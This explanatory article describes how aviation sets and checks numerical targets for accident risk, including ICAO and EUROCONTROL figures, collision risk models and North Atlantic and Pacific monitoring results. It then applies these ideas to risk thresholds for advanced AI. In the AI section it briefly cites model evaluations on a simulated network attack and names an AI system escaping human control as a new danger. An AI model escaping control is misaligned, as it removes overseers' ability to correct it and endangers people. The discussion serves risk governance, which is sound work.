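# Target level of safety: aviation's numerical risk goals as a model for AI risk thresholds

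## Setting the target in aviation

A target level of safety (TLS) is the highest accident rate that designers may build into a system. Air traffic authorities use these targets to decide how close together aircraft may fly. In the best-known example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, allows 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from the loss of vertical separation between aircraft. Such targets date from the 1970s, and some researchers who want numerical limits on the risks of advanced AI now use them as a model.

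### Why the ocean needed a calculation

Over land, controllers watch aircraft on radar and can turn one away when two come too close. Ground radar does not reach past the horizon, so for decades controllers in mid-Atlantic worked from flight plans and from positions that crews reported by radio. An aircraft could stray from its track or height for some time before anyone knew. Safety therefore depended on the planned spacing between aircraft, which had to meet the separation minimum, the smallest vertical or horizontal distance that controllers may allow between two aircraft. The *TLS Apportionment Method* (2003), a draft from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, includes in its model of en-route control a "tactical" function, which detects developing conflicts from surveillance data and resolves them. To model oceanic flight, the analyst removes that function.

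Spacing aircraft farther apart lowers the risk of collision but wastes time and fuel, because fewer aircraft can use the best routes and heights. Collisions are far too rare for planners to have found the right distance by trying several and counting them. Planners instead had to calculate how often aircraft would collide at a given spacing, and they needed a target to compare the result with. *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems* (Brooker, 2002) traces the target level of safety (TLS) to this problem, which first arose with passenger jets over the North Atlantic. Authorities later applied the same target to controlled en-route airspace in general.

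Brooker calls the TLS a "design hurdle", the accident rate that a system should achieve. It does not predict the actual rate, which analysts must estimate separately. A system may do much better than its TLS, or may miss it and still run for decades without a crash. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method for navigation projects, also treats the TLS as an objective that designers receive before they build.

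### The main values

Several aviation targets look alike on paper and limit quite different things.

| Target | Rate per flight hour | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO, one dimension | 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents | En-route mid-air collisions from loss of vertical, lateral or longitudinal separation, each taken alone |
| ICAO, all three dimensions | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents | En-route mid-air collisions in controlled airspace, whatever the cause |
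| EUROCONTROL (ESARR 4) | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents | Accidents of any type, fatal or not, to which air traffic management directly contributes |
| Aircraft certification | 10⁻⁹ | Each single failure condition in an aircraft's own systems that could cause a catastrophe |

ICAO's figure covers human error as well as equipment error. If a crew and a controller misunderstand each other and the aircraft flies at the wrong level, the resulting risk counts against the target. The target usually excludes terrorism. It counts fatal accidents, and a collision that is fatal on two aircraft counts as two.

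EUROCONTROL's 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ is easy to confuse with ICAO's total because the two numbers are so close. EUROCONTROL's figure comes from its 2001 regulation *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM*, usually called ESARR 4, and covers runway collisions and flights into terrain as well as mid-air collisions. "Accident" here includes serious injury and major structural damage. Air traffic management (ATM) contributes "directly" when an ATM event is in the causal chain and the accident would not have happened without it.

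Papers on AI risk usually quote the certification figure of 10⁻⁹. This figure applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many, so it does not limit the overall chance of a crash per flight hour. Some equipment must meet both aircraft certification and air traffic control requirements. EUROCONTROL gives the example of a radar transponder, which must not endanger the aircraft carrying it and must work well enough for controllers to rely on it.

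Brooker illustrates ICAO's total by supposing that British controllers handle 1 million en-route flight hours a year, indefinitely. At 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour, that gives 0.015 fatal accidents a year. Each collision counts as two accidents, so the target corresponds to one collision, with some 200 deaths, in about 134 years.

### From an accident record to a number

EUROCONTROL's draft works through each choice involved in setting such a figure and includes a short example for en-route mid-air collisions.

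The analyst first decides what counts as an accident. EUROCONTROL counts those that cause at least one death within 30 days, including deaths on the ground or aboard another aircraft. The definition hardly matters for mid-air collisions, since practically all of them are fatal, but it matters a lot for taxiway collisions, where EUROCONTROL puts the ratio of all accidents to fatal ones at 97 to 1.

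A target also needs a unit of exposure. Hours work well for cruising flight but badly for landings, and even a rate per flight can hide where most of the risk lies. Of the 20 fatal landing accidents in EUROCONTROL's data, 17 followed non-precision approaches, in which the crew has no electronic glideslope to guide the descent. Only about 8% of approaches are non-precision, but they carry roughly 60 times the risk of the others per landing.

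The record covers large Western-built commercial jets worldwide from 1990 to 2002, with 129 fatal accidents in 207.4 million flights. According to EUROCONTROL, the main constraint on choosing a record is the need for a count of flights as well as accidents. Boeing had counted the flights for these jets. Only three of the accidents were mid-air collisions: Tripoli in 1992, Delhi in 1996 and Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002. In each case the other aircraft was outside the dataset, so the collision counted as one accident rather than two.

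Flying grew safer over those years, so the average overstates the rate at the end of them. Three events are too few to show a trend, so EUROCONTROL used the trend in 1,260 reported near misses involving commercial aircraft in the United Kingdom. These fell by 4.5% a year, the same pace as fatal accidents of all kinds. Eight years of decline at that pace, from the middle of the period to 2004, reduce the rate to 0.69 times the average. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that new collision-avoidance equipment and a change in how officials classified near misses may each explain part of the fall.

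The adjustment for traffic growth follows from a policy objective that European states had adopted: the number of accidents caused by ATM should not increase. To meet it, the permitted accident rate has to fall as fast as traffic rises. EUROCONTROL used its high forecast of 5.3% growth a year, to leave a margin, and applied it over the 11 years to 2015, which gives a factor of 0.55. The target is rounded only at the last step, so that it does not look more exact than it is.

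| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | 3 aircraft involvements ÷ 207.4 million flights | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight |
| Trend to 2004 | × 0.69 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ per flight |
| En-route share | × 36%, ÷ 1.22 en-route hours per flight | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Traffic growth to 2015 | × 0.55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Rounding | to one significant figure | 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the top row. EUROCONTROL gives a 90% confidence range of 0.05 to 5 times the estimate for a rate based on a single event, and 0.4 to 2 times for one based on five. The same statistics give roughly 0.3 to 2.6 times for three events, so the unrounded target could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4 × 10⁻⁹. The growth forecast matters much less. Using the most likely figure of 3.7% a year instead of the high one changes the factor to 0.66 but leaves the rounded target at 2 ×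 10⁻⁹.

EUROCONTROL calculated a European rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, more than double the worldwide rate, from two mid-air collisions 26 years apart, at Zagreb and Überlingen. It made no correction for the difference because it considered two events too few to justify one.

EUROCONTROL also recommends setting a target somewhat below the estimated risk when the estimate is uncertain, to err on the side of safety. In its example, it lists the uncertainties but makes no reduction. It had warned that the low end of the range could produce targets too strict to be practical. It then rounds the figure up from 1.6 to 2.

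### How EUROCONTROL reached 1.55 × 10⁻⁸

The history of the ESARR 4 figure is less clear. In a mailing list post titled *A different Historical Question*, Spriggs (2017), an engineer at the British air traffic company NATS, recalled that someone had analysed accidents to Western-built commercial aircraft and someone else had applied an improvement factor, giving 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight. The average flight was then conventionally taken to last 90 minutes, so this was divided by 1.5 to give 1.54 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, which was rounded up to 1.55 × 10⁻⁸. Spriggs had lost the references and wanted to find them again because a standard from outside commercial aviation gave the average flight time as 89.4 minutes, a number obtained by dividing one published figure by the other.

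EUROCONTROL's own papers confirm part of this. ESARR 4 prints both figures, 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. The method appears in EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004), which adapts the original policy paper for use by single countries:

1. Take the yearly number of accidents, from the record for 1988 to 1999.
2. Multiply it by the share to which ATM directly contributed, for which the policy paper used 2%.
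3. Divide by the flight hours, or the flights, expected in 2015.

The "improvement factor" that Spriggs recalls fits the last step, since holding the yearly number constant while traffic grows means the rate must fall. The 90-minute convention does not appear in this account, where the rates per hour and per flight each come from a forecast and neither is converted from the other. The convention is still plausible, because EUROCONTROL's later draft also assumes that an average European flight lasts 1.5 hours.

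The 2% deserves the most scrutiny of these inputs because the target is proportional to it, so a 4% share would have doubled the permitted accident rate. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005) says that the maximum acceptable contribution of ATM was set by professional judgement, and that 20 years of accident history were then used to confirm that the judgement was credible. EUROCONTROL did not rely on the data alone because safety records across Europe were inconsistent, and if they made ATM look safer than it was, a target drawn from them would have been too strict. The target is still stated to three significant digits, although it depends on an expert estimate given to only one.

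EUROCONTROL wrote down its assumptions because, in its experience, people forget them and then use a target beyond its original purpose. The 89.4-minute flight is a small example of this.

The 2015 targets in EUROCONTROL's draft provide a rough check on the ESARR 4 value. EUROCONTROL converted them from fatal accidents to all accidents, kept only the share due to ATM (72% for mid-air collisions, about 4% for flights into terrain) and added them up. The total was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, 1.6 times the ESARR 4 value, which EUROCONTROL considered good agreement. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the total comes from taxiway collisions and the record contains no fatal ones. EUROCONTROL instead used a modelled estimate of 0.7 events and multiplied it by the ratio of 97 mentioned above.

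### Dividing the target among causes

A limit for the whole of air traffic management must be divided before an engineer can use it to decide how reliable one radar display must be. ICAO's total is split evenly among the three dimensions, and Brooker describes a further split of the vertical third. One part, which engineers call technical risk, covers errors in holding the planned height, chiefly altimeter error. The other, operational risk, covers everything else, including mistakes by pilots and controllers.

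Under ESARR 4, the organisations that run air traffic services decide how to divide the risk limit among the parts of their systems, subject to approval by their national regulator. EUROCONTROL warns that a provider could split its system into many parts and let each one use up the full limit. The EUROCONTROL apportionment draft adds that some risk remains even when every component works exactly to specification, because the specification permits some error. Only the margin between that residual risk and the TLS is available for failures, so if the residual risk already exceeds the TLS, making the components more reliable cannot make the system acceptable.

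The division requires further assumptions. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, which sets out a later joint scheme by several air navigation service providers (ANSPs), assumes 100 hazards for each air traffic services unit. It also uses a different accident record (2000 to 2009), growth factor (1.16 from 2007 to 2018) and flight length (1.66 hours). For serious incidents, one step below accidents, it allows 1,000 times the frequency allowed for accidents, whereas EUROCONTROL's 2003 draft had suggested 100 times. ESARR 4 gives no European figure for incidents because EUROCONTROL did not have enough data to set one in 2001.

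### Objections to the method

A past accident rate shows what aviation achieved, not what people should accept. If two more large Western jets had collided with each other between 1990 and 2002, the count in the worked example would have risen from three to five and the target from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a worse record would have led to a more lenient limit. A country with no recorded accidents has the opposite problem, because it would derive a target of zero. EUROCONTROL suggests that such countries look for records in ICAO's database and, if they find none, adopt the European figure.

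The rule that accidents must not increase partly answers the objection, because it adds a judgement about acceptability that the data cannot provide. But it assumes, without justification, that the present number of accidents is tolerable. Two safeguards limit the effect of this assumption. Targets extrapolated from accident rates become stricter with each revision, because the rates have fallen over time. ESARR 4 also requires providers to improve safety further "whenever reasonable", even after they have met the numerical target.

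EUROCONTROL objects on practical grounds to its own example, in which every target is lowered at the same pace regardless of what causes the accidents. This would require precision approaches, which are already safe, to become safer, when equipping more runways for them might prevent more deaths.

EUROCONTROL also found "many gaps and inconsistencies" when it compared targets across all accident types and phases of flight. *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (Brooker, 2004) objects that many targets are decades old, take no account of later improvements in safety and refer to no particular year. Brooker thinks a consistent set is feasible, though some values would have to become much more demanding. In the worked example, the target for en-route mid-air collisions is 2 × 10⁻⁹, about one-seventh of ICAO's 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the same kind of accident. However, EUROCONTROL also wanted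 to avoid constant revision, which would give designers a "moving target".

Other critics question the target's unit. In *On a dimensionless alternative to the ICAO target level of safety* (2015), Campos and Marques replace the rate per hour with a measure that has no unit of time or distance. They calculate the collision probability at which aircraft on parallel tracks just meet ICAO's target, then look for a dimensionless quantity that gives the same result. Planners can use the new measure to trade navigation accuracy against spacing, so that better position-keeping allows more traffic at the same level of safety. Because Campos and Marques calibrate the measure to ICAO's figure, it shares that figure's strengths and flaws.

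In *Integrating Public Safety Standards for Commercial Space and Aviation* (2018), a paper that the United States presented to an ICAO conference, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the difficulty of reconciling risk limits for aviation and rocket launches. The FAA's air traffic arm permits one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours or control operations. Its space office permits one casualty, meaning a death or a serious injury, per million launches or re-entries. Simple arithmetic can't convert one limit into the other, because a launch exposes nearby aircraft to falling debris for minutes, so averaging the risk over flight hours would be invalid. Applying the aviation limit to launches wouldn't work either, because the airspace closed for one launch from Cape Canaveral could stretch from Florida to the middle of Europe.

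The FAA settled on a compromise that it calls an "acceptable level of risk". An aircraft near a launch may face a risk of up to 1 in 10 million, but it must cross the rocket's path at an angle of more than 30 degrees and may not circle or loiter in the higher-risk area. The FAA also allows no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months to face a risk above the normal target. Its air traffic target had never included such a cap. The FAA set the cap to give 95% confidence of no fatal accident in an 80-year lifetime. If 6,412 aircraft a year each ran the full 1-in-10-million risk for 80 years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.051, which leaves a 95% chance of none. The FAA treats the arrangement as temporary because it accepts more risk during launches than at other times. It plans to return to the ordinary target once it has software that can close and reopen airspace as a launch unfolds.

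## Checking whether aviation meets the target

### What an accident-free record can prove

Counting accidents cannot show whether a system meets its TLS, because aviation's target rates are so low that a system whose collision rate is well above the target could still have no collisions on record.

Brooker models collisions with the Poisson distribution because they are rare and largely independent of one another. If the expected number of collisions is *a*, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵃ, which falls to 5% when *a* is about 3. An analyst who has seen no collisions can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the expected number was below about 3. The upper limit rises to 4.74 after one collision and 6.30 after two.

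At ICAO's total target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour, one collision (two accidents) is expected in about 133 million flight hours. If those hours pass without a collision, the upper limit is 3 collisions in 133 million hours, or 2.25 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That equals 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour, three times the target. After only 1 million collision-free hours, the upper limit is 400 times the target.

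Bringing the limit down to the target would take 400 million collision-free flight hours. The target for vertical separation alone is a third as large, so it would take 1.2 billion hours. Aircraft flew 2.39 million hours in the high-level airspace over the North Atlantic in 2025, according to ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025). At that rate, reaching 1.2 billion hours would take about 500 years.

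Brooker thinks Bayesian methods, which combine new data with a prior estimate, do not help much because nobody has good prior knowledge about such rare events. Brooker recommends splitting the risk into independent factors, each with a probability of perhaps one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Analysts can measure each factor with reasonable confidence and multiply them to get the accident rate.

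### The collision risk model

Peter Reich, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, developed a collision risk model in the 1960s. Its descendants produce the estimated accident rates that authorities compare with the TLS. Such models played a part in the decision to halve vertical separation over parts of the North Atlantic from 2,000 feet to 1,000, according to FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998). FAA/EUROCONTROL found no official indication that anyone had used probabilistic models to set radar separation, and concluded that it depended largely on keeping the images of two aircraft apart on a screen, with a margin added.

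The 1,000-foot rule applies between 29,000 and 41,000 feet and is known as the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). For aircraft that are trying to hold their correct heights, a simplified version of the model is:

accidents per flight hour = n × Py × Pz

- n is the number of other aircraft that each aircraft passes per flight hour on the same route, one level above or below. Both aircraft count the passing, which is how one collision comes to count as two accidents.
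- Py is the probability that the two aircraft overlap sideways as they pass, so that one is directly above the other.
- Pz is the probability that they overlap vertically, although their assigned heights are 1,000 feet apart.

The full model adds terms for aircraft that drift into each other while passing and treats same-direction and opposite-direction traffic separately.

Analysts get n from traffic samples and Py from recorded tracks. Pz is harder to estimate because they almost never see two aircraft lose the full 1,000 feet of vertical separation between them. They fit a curve to ordinary height errors of tens of feet, then calculate how often the errors of two aircraft would add up to 1,000 feet.

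Suppose an aircraft passes two others an hour and the two aircraft overlap sideways in 5% of passings. Then n × Py is 0.1. The limit for technical risk, the part due to normal equipment error, is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so Pz can be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The table below assumes aircraft 60 feet tall and a double-exponential error curve, which Brooker considers close to the observed data.

| Standard deviation of height error | Pz, levels 1,000 feet apart | Technical risk per flight hour | Pz, both aircraft at the same level |
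|---|---|---|---|
| 85 feet | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.45 |
| 71 feet | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.52 |
| 57 feet | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.61 |

The first row uses the error that a 1993 European study found for long- and medium-range aircraft, and its risk is more than 20 times the limit. Reducing the error by a third lowers the technical risk by a factor of about 1,600. This sensitivity is also a weakness of the method, because the result depends on the far end of a curve, where there are few or no measurements.

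Regulators therefore keep checking altimeters after aircraft enter service. ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2026) explains that an altimeter fault is especially dangerous because pilots, controllers and collision-avoidance equipment all rely on the same wrong reading. Monitoring agencies compare each aircraft's true height, measured by satellite positioning or ground receivers, with the height its altimeter shows. The error may not exceed 245 feet on any aircraft. Two American monitoring agencies identified 278 aircraft with large altimetry errors between 2016 and 2026, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026). Common causes include blocked pressure ports and damaged paint around the sensors.

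### Aircraft at the wrong height

An accurate altimeter does not protect an aircraft whose crew has climbed to the wrong level. ICAO defines a large height deviation as any departure of 300 feet or more from the height that controllers assigned or coordinated. These deviations account for most of the operational risk. Operational risk has no separate limit, but technical and operational risk together may not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁹.

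The last column of the table shows why such events matter so much. An aircraft flying at another's level has lost its 1,000 feet of vertical separation, and Pz rises from less than one in a million to about 0.5. If it passes two aircraft an hour at that level, again with a 5% chance of sideways overlap, and nobody intervenes, the expected rate is 0.05 collisions, or 0.1 fatal accidents, per hour. One such hour in every 20 million flight hours would account for all the accidents the target allows.

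Better navigation increases the risk of collision in this situation. Aircraft that follow the centre of a route to within a few metres are more likely to overlap sideways, so Py rises. Accurate height-keeping has the same effect on Pz, as the last column also shows. Reich recognised this "navigation paradox" in the 1960s. Brooker estimates that, without intervention, about 1 in 2,700 serious losses of separation would lead to a collision if the aircraft's heights were random. Because aircraft hold the same few levels so accurately, the estimate is nearer 1 in 470.

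Oceanic crews counter the paradox by deliberately flying off the centreline. They are supposed to choose at random between the centreline and lines one or two nautical miles to its right, so that two aircraft going the same way share a line only a third of the time. Some operators defeat the purpose by favouring one line. ICAO found that one operator's aircraft flew the one-mile offset 99.9% of the time, which puts nearly all of them on the same line.

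Analysts can apply altimeter measurements to a whole population of aircraft, but they have to assess each large height deviation individually. They need to know how far the aircraft strayed, for how long, and what traffic was around it. Over the North Atlantic, an expert group reviews every report and decides whether the event carried any risk. A group of mathematicians then calculates the annual estimate.

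### Results from two regions

The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency (AAMA) assesses airspace that includes the Brisbane and Melbourne regions, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Nauru. For 2025, AAMA's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2026) puts technical risk at 0.10 × 10⁻⁹ and operational risk at 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The total of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ is less than half the target, but up from 0.92 × 10⁻⁹ the year before.

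Of the 123 large height deviations, 109 involved mistakes by crews or controllers, or misunderstandings between them. The largest group, 38, came from poor coordination when one control unit handed an aircraft to another. In the riskiest event, an aircraft appeared on the Australian controllers' display about eight minutes after crossing the boundary from Indonesian airspace, and nobody had told them it was coming. Three equipment failures aboard aircraft accounted for 12 of the 102 minutes spent at wrong heights.

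ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) gives a vertical risk estimate for the North Atlantic in 2024 of 33.1 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour, more than six times the target. It also reports 2.25 million flight hours and no accidents. At the estimated rate, that much flying would lead to 0.074 expected accidents a year, or one collision in about 27 years, since a collision counts as two accidents. At the target rate, it would lead to one collision in about 178 years. One year without a collision is weak evidence about which rate is closer to the true one, because the probability of such a year is 96% at the estimated rate and 99% at the target.

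Confusing fatal accidents with collisions makes these conversions wrong by a factor of two, because each collision counts as two fatal accidents. ICAO equates the target with one fatal accident in about 83 years at 2025 traffic levels, or one collision in about 167 years. ICAO's Asia-Pacific guidance in one place states the technical limit in collisions per flight hour, but the monitoring agencies apply it to fatal accidents.

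| Airspace and year | Flight hours (millions) | Technical risk (× 10⁻⁹) | Operational risk (× 10⁻⁹) | Total vertical risk (× 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, Melbourne and adjoining regions, 2025 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Asia, 2025 | 11.12 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.55 |
| Pacific, 2025 | 1.96 | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
| North Atlantic, 2024 | 2.25 | not given | not given | 33.1 |
| North Atlantic, 2025 | 2.39 | not given | not given | 22.0 |

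The tenfold difference in estimated risk between Australia and the North Atlantic probably owes more to how many other aircraft were nearby, and how each model treats them, than to how long aircraft spent at the wrong height. In 2025 that time was about 1.3 hours per million flight hours in AAMA's airspace and 1.4 over the North Atlantic, though the two regions may not count it in quite the same way.

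### The response to a missed target

The North Atlantic exceeded the vertical target every year from 2022 to 2025, with estimates of 8.8, 20.3, 33.1 and 22.0 × 10⁻⁹. The 2025 estimate corresponds to about one collision every 38 years. Two long events made up 44% of that estimate, but without them it would have been 12.4 × 10⁻⁹, still above the target.

Coordination errors between control units were the most common cause of the risk-bearing events in 2025. ICAO links some of these errors to flights avoiding bad weather and to interference with satellite navigation, both of which give controllers more to coordinate. Crews also left their track to avoid storms without changing height as the rules require. Aircraft spent only about three and a quarter hours at unprotected levels in the whole year.

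No measure that ICAO lists stopped flights or restored the 2,000-foot minimum, and traffic reached a record in 2025. The authorities worked on several causes instead:

- They extended satellite surveillance, because two deviations had gone undetected for 170 and 77 minutes.
- They sent guidance to operators on common errors, satellite interference and the use of offsets.
- They began a review of the region's safety indicators, which will include the "realism" of the target itself.
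- They started to revise the collision risk model.

The last two could make the excess disappear without making any flight safer. There is a reasonable case for a new model, because one that uses the actual paths of aircraft can take into account that a stray aircraft had no others near it. ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Sixty Second Meeting* (2026) says the revised model may reduce the influence of a few long events. The mathematicians will run the old and new models in parallel for 2026 and compare the results before anyone adopts the change.

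ICAO judged the region "operationally sound today" overall. It also wrote in its annual report that the airspace meets or exceeds global expectations even if it misses the target "in an individual calendar year". That description is generous, because the region missed the target four years in a row. However, there are some signs of real improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, large height deviations per flight hour fell by 12% and the share of time at unprotected levels fell by 29%.

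The Pacific also missed its target in 2025. One deviation there lasted 64 minutes after a technical fault in the coordination between control units. The authorities changed the software and gave controllers refresher training. The estimated risk for traffic between Hawaii and the American mainland was 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, still above the target but down from 15.1 × 10⁻⁹ in 2024. ICAO attributes the drop to corrective action by the control units. In aviation, then, missing a TLS leads to investigation and repair while operations continue.

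### Disputes about the estimates

Brooker argues that a risk estimate for a proposed system is an "assertion", because neither logic nor statistics can show beforehand that the system will meet its target. Brooker was discussing a proposal to make pilots, instead of controllers, responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Brooker took the argument from a debate about nuclear power, in which two critics objected to a core-melt probability of 0.0000346 for a reactor that nobody had built.

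The objection is weaker for airspace already in use, where altimeter measurements and recorded deviations support the inputs. Even there, nobody can check the final figure against accidents. ICAO's annual report gives the North Atlantic estimate to three digits with no range of uncertainty, although two events account for nearly half of it. Brooker proposes making every step of the reasoning open to challenge, which rules out commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect.

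Human error is the hardest part to model. Engineers can test how often a component fails, but a person's error rate depends on the task, the workload and the time available to notice a mistake. Brooker cites the psychologist Neville Moray, who called expert judgement "a polite name for 'expert guesses'". Detailed models of a control room need more probabilities than anyone can measure, and using cautious assumptions for the missing ones tends to produce estimates too pessimistic to be useful.

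Brooker proposes a simpler model with three factors: the rate of serious separation breaches, the chance that a breach would become a collision if nobody acted, and the chance that the warnings and the people responding to them all fail. If the second factor is 1 in 470 and the third is 1 in 100, the system could have one serious breach every 2,800 flight hours and still meet ICAO's total target. Breaches at that rate are frequent enough to measure, but the third factor would have to come from simulator trials with planted errors. These trials need long stretches of normal flying so that crews do not expect trouble.

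Monitoring agencies count deviations that have already happened instead of predicting human error, so their risk estimates depend on honest reporting. In 2025, Indonesian airspace produced one deviation report for every 4,349 flight hours and Southeast Asian airspace one for every 46,259. Several Asian control regions had months with no reports over the past three years, which led their monitoring agency to suspect under-reporting. Myanmar sent no height deviation reports for 2025, and Afghanistan has sent no data since August 2021. The low operational risk for Asia in the table may therefore reflect missing reports as well as good control. In the extreme case, North Korea's airspace had 319 flight hours, no reported deviations and an estimated risk of exactly zero.

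Reporting also distorts other indicators. The North Atlantic met only 4 of its 11 safety targets in 2024, and ICAO describes the ones it missed as "detection-based". Several of these count reported events, so a region that gets better at finding mistakes can appear less safe. The collision risk estimate is also affected, since it omits undetected deviations.

Another dispute concerns cockpit collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ICAO policy requires separation to meet the TLS without counting the collisions these systems prevent. Brooker finds this irrational because the TLS was always a target for the whole system, and both separation rules and cockpit warnings reduce the probability of a collision without guaranteeing safety. If the North Atlantic estimates follow the policy, they overstate the chance of a collision.

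There are reasons to be careful about giving credit, however. A cockpit warning system cannot correct for a faulty altimeter when it relies on the same reading. These systems can also cause collisions by sending an aircraft into the path of another. One study put this risk at 4% of the collision risk before the systems were introduced. Brooker accepts that no credit is due for pilots looking out of the window, since in flight tests this worked less than half the time without an alert.

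## Choosing a risk limit for advanced AI

### Three kinds of threshold

A TLS limits harm directly, as a number of fatal accidents. Most of the limits that now apply to advanced AI work differently. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds by what they measure:

- **Compute thresholds** measure the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.
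- **Capability thresholds** specify an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon, at which the developer must add safety measures.
- **Risk thresholds** limit the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a new model may not raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points.

A TLS is a risk threshold, as opposed to a compute or capability threshold. Of these three quantities, the easiest to measure are the least closely tied to harm. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, but that figure is a very rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Capability tests are a better guide to harm, but they leave out how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well their targets are defended. A risk threshold takes all of this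 into account but needs a risk estimate, which is hard to make. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using compute as a first filter and using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits on risk. Capability thresholds that aren't based on a common measure of risk can treat similar models very differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as having "High" cyber capability, which triggered extra safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold,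 because Anthropic's policy did not have one. Anthropic limited access to the model voluntarily.

### What the limit covers

Before choosing a number, a regulator has to decide which harms to count. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting economic damage for cyber risks and deaths for biological ones. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use both measures, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures specify how severe the harm must be, but not how probable.

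Many regulators set one limit for individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of being killed by an activity, and another for societal risk, which is the chance of a single event killing many people. The fewer dangers a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because the risks from separate dangers add up. American regulators once limited the risk to the public from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million.

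The period over which risk is measured also matters. Aviation measures risk per flight hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. An hourly limit suits aircraft because their numbers change slowly, but a company can copy software in minutes. If the aircraft certification limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applied to an AI system that runs continuously (8,760 hours a year), one copy could cause about 9 × 10⁻⁶ catastrophic events a year, or one in about 114,000 years. A million copies at the same rate would cause about nine a year. Keeping the total for all million copies below one event in a million years would require an hourly limit of about 10⁻¹⁶ per copy. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so many could fail in the same way on the same day.

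A yearly limit on the total avoids this problem. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which fits the business cycle, but they point out that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, in which case a one-year window would miss the resulting harm.

American nuclear regulators apply their individual limit to people within 1 mile of a plant and their societal limit to the population within 50 miles. An AI limit probably has to cover the whole world, because AI companies sell their services globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected computer.

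The regulator also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by the model. Koessler and colleagues start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, much as ESARR 4 does for air traffic management. Under that test alone, a huge number of remote effects would count, so they suggest that a limit could cover only direct harms. Such a limit would include deaths from an AI-assisted attack but exclude the losses of workers whom AI displaces.

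### Total risk or added risk

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks and terrorism, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, which is the increase that AI causes. They want regulators to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, has no earlier level of risk to subtract.

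The difficulty is choosing the baseline. If a developer compares each model with those already on the market, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing. For example, if each release adds 10% to the risk from existing models, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a "slippery slope" and consider it especially dangerous for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once they are available for anyone to download. Koessler and colleagues see a related problem if companies may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, since each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

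A baseline with a fixed date prevents this drift. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help to that of the tools available in 2021, and one Anthropic threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as a possible reference point.

### How strict to make it

EUROCONTROL could project its targets from a record of accidents, but AI has little comparable history, so a regulator needs another starting point. Koessler and colleagues found three possible starting points in other industries.

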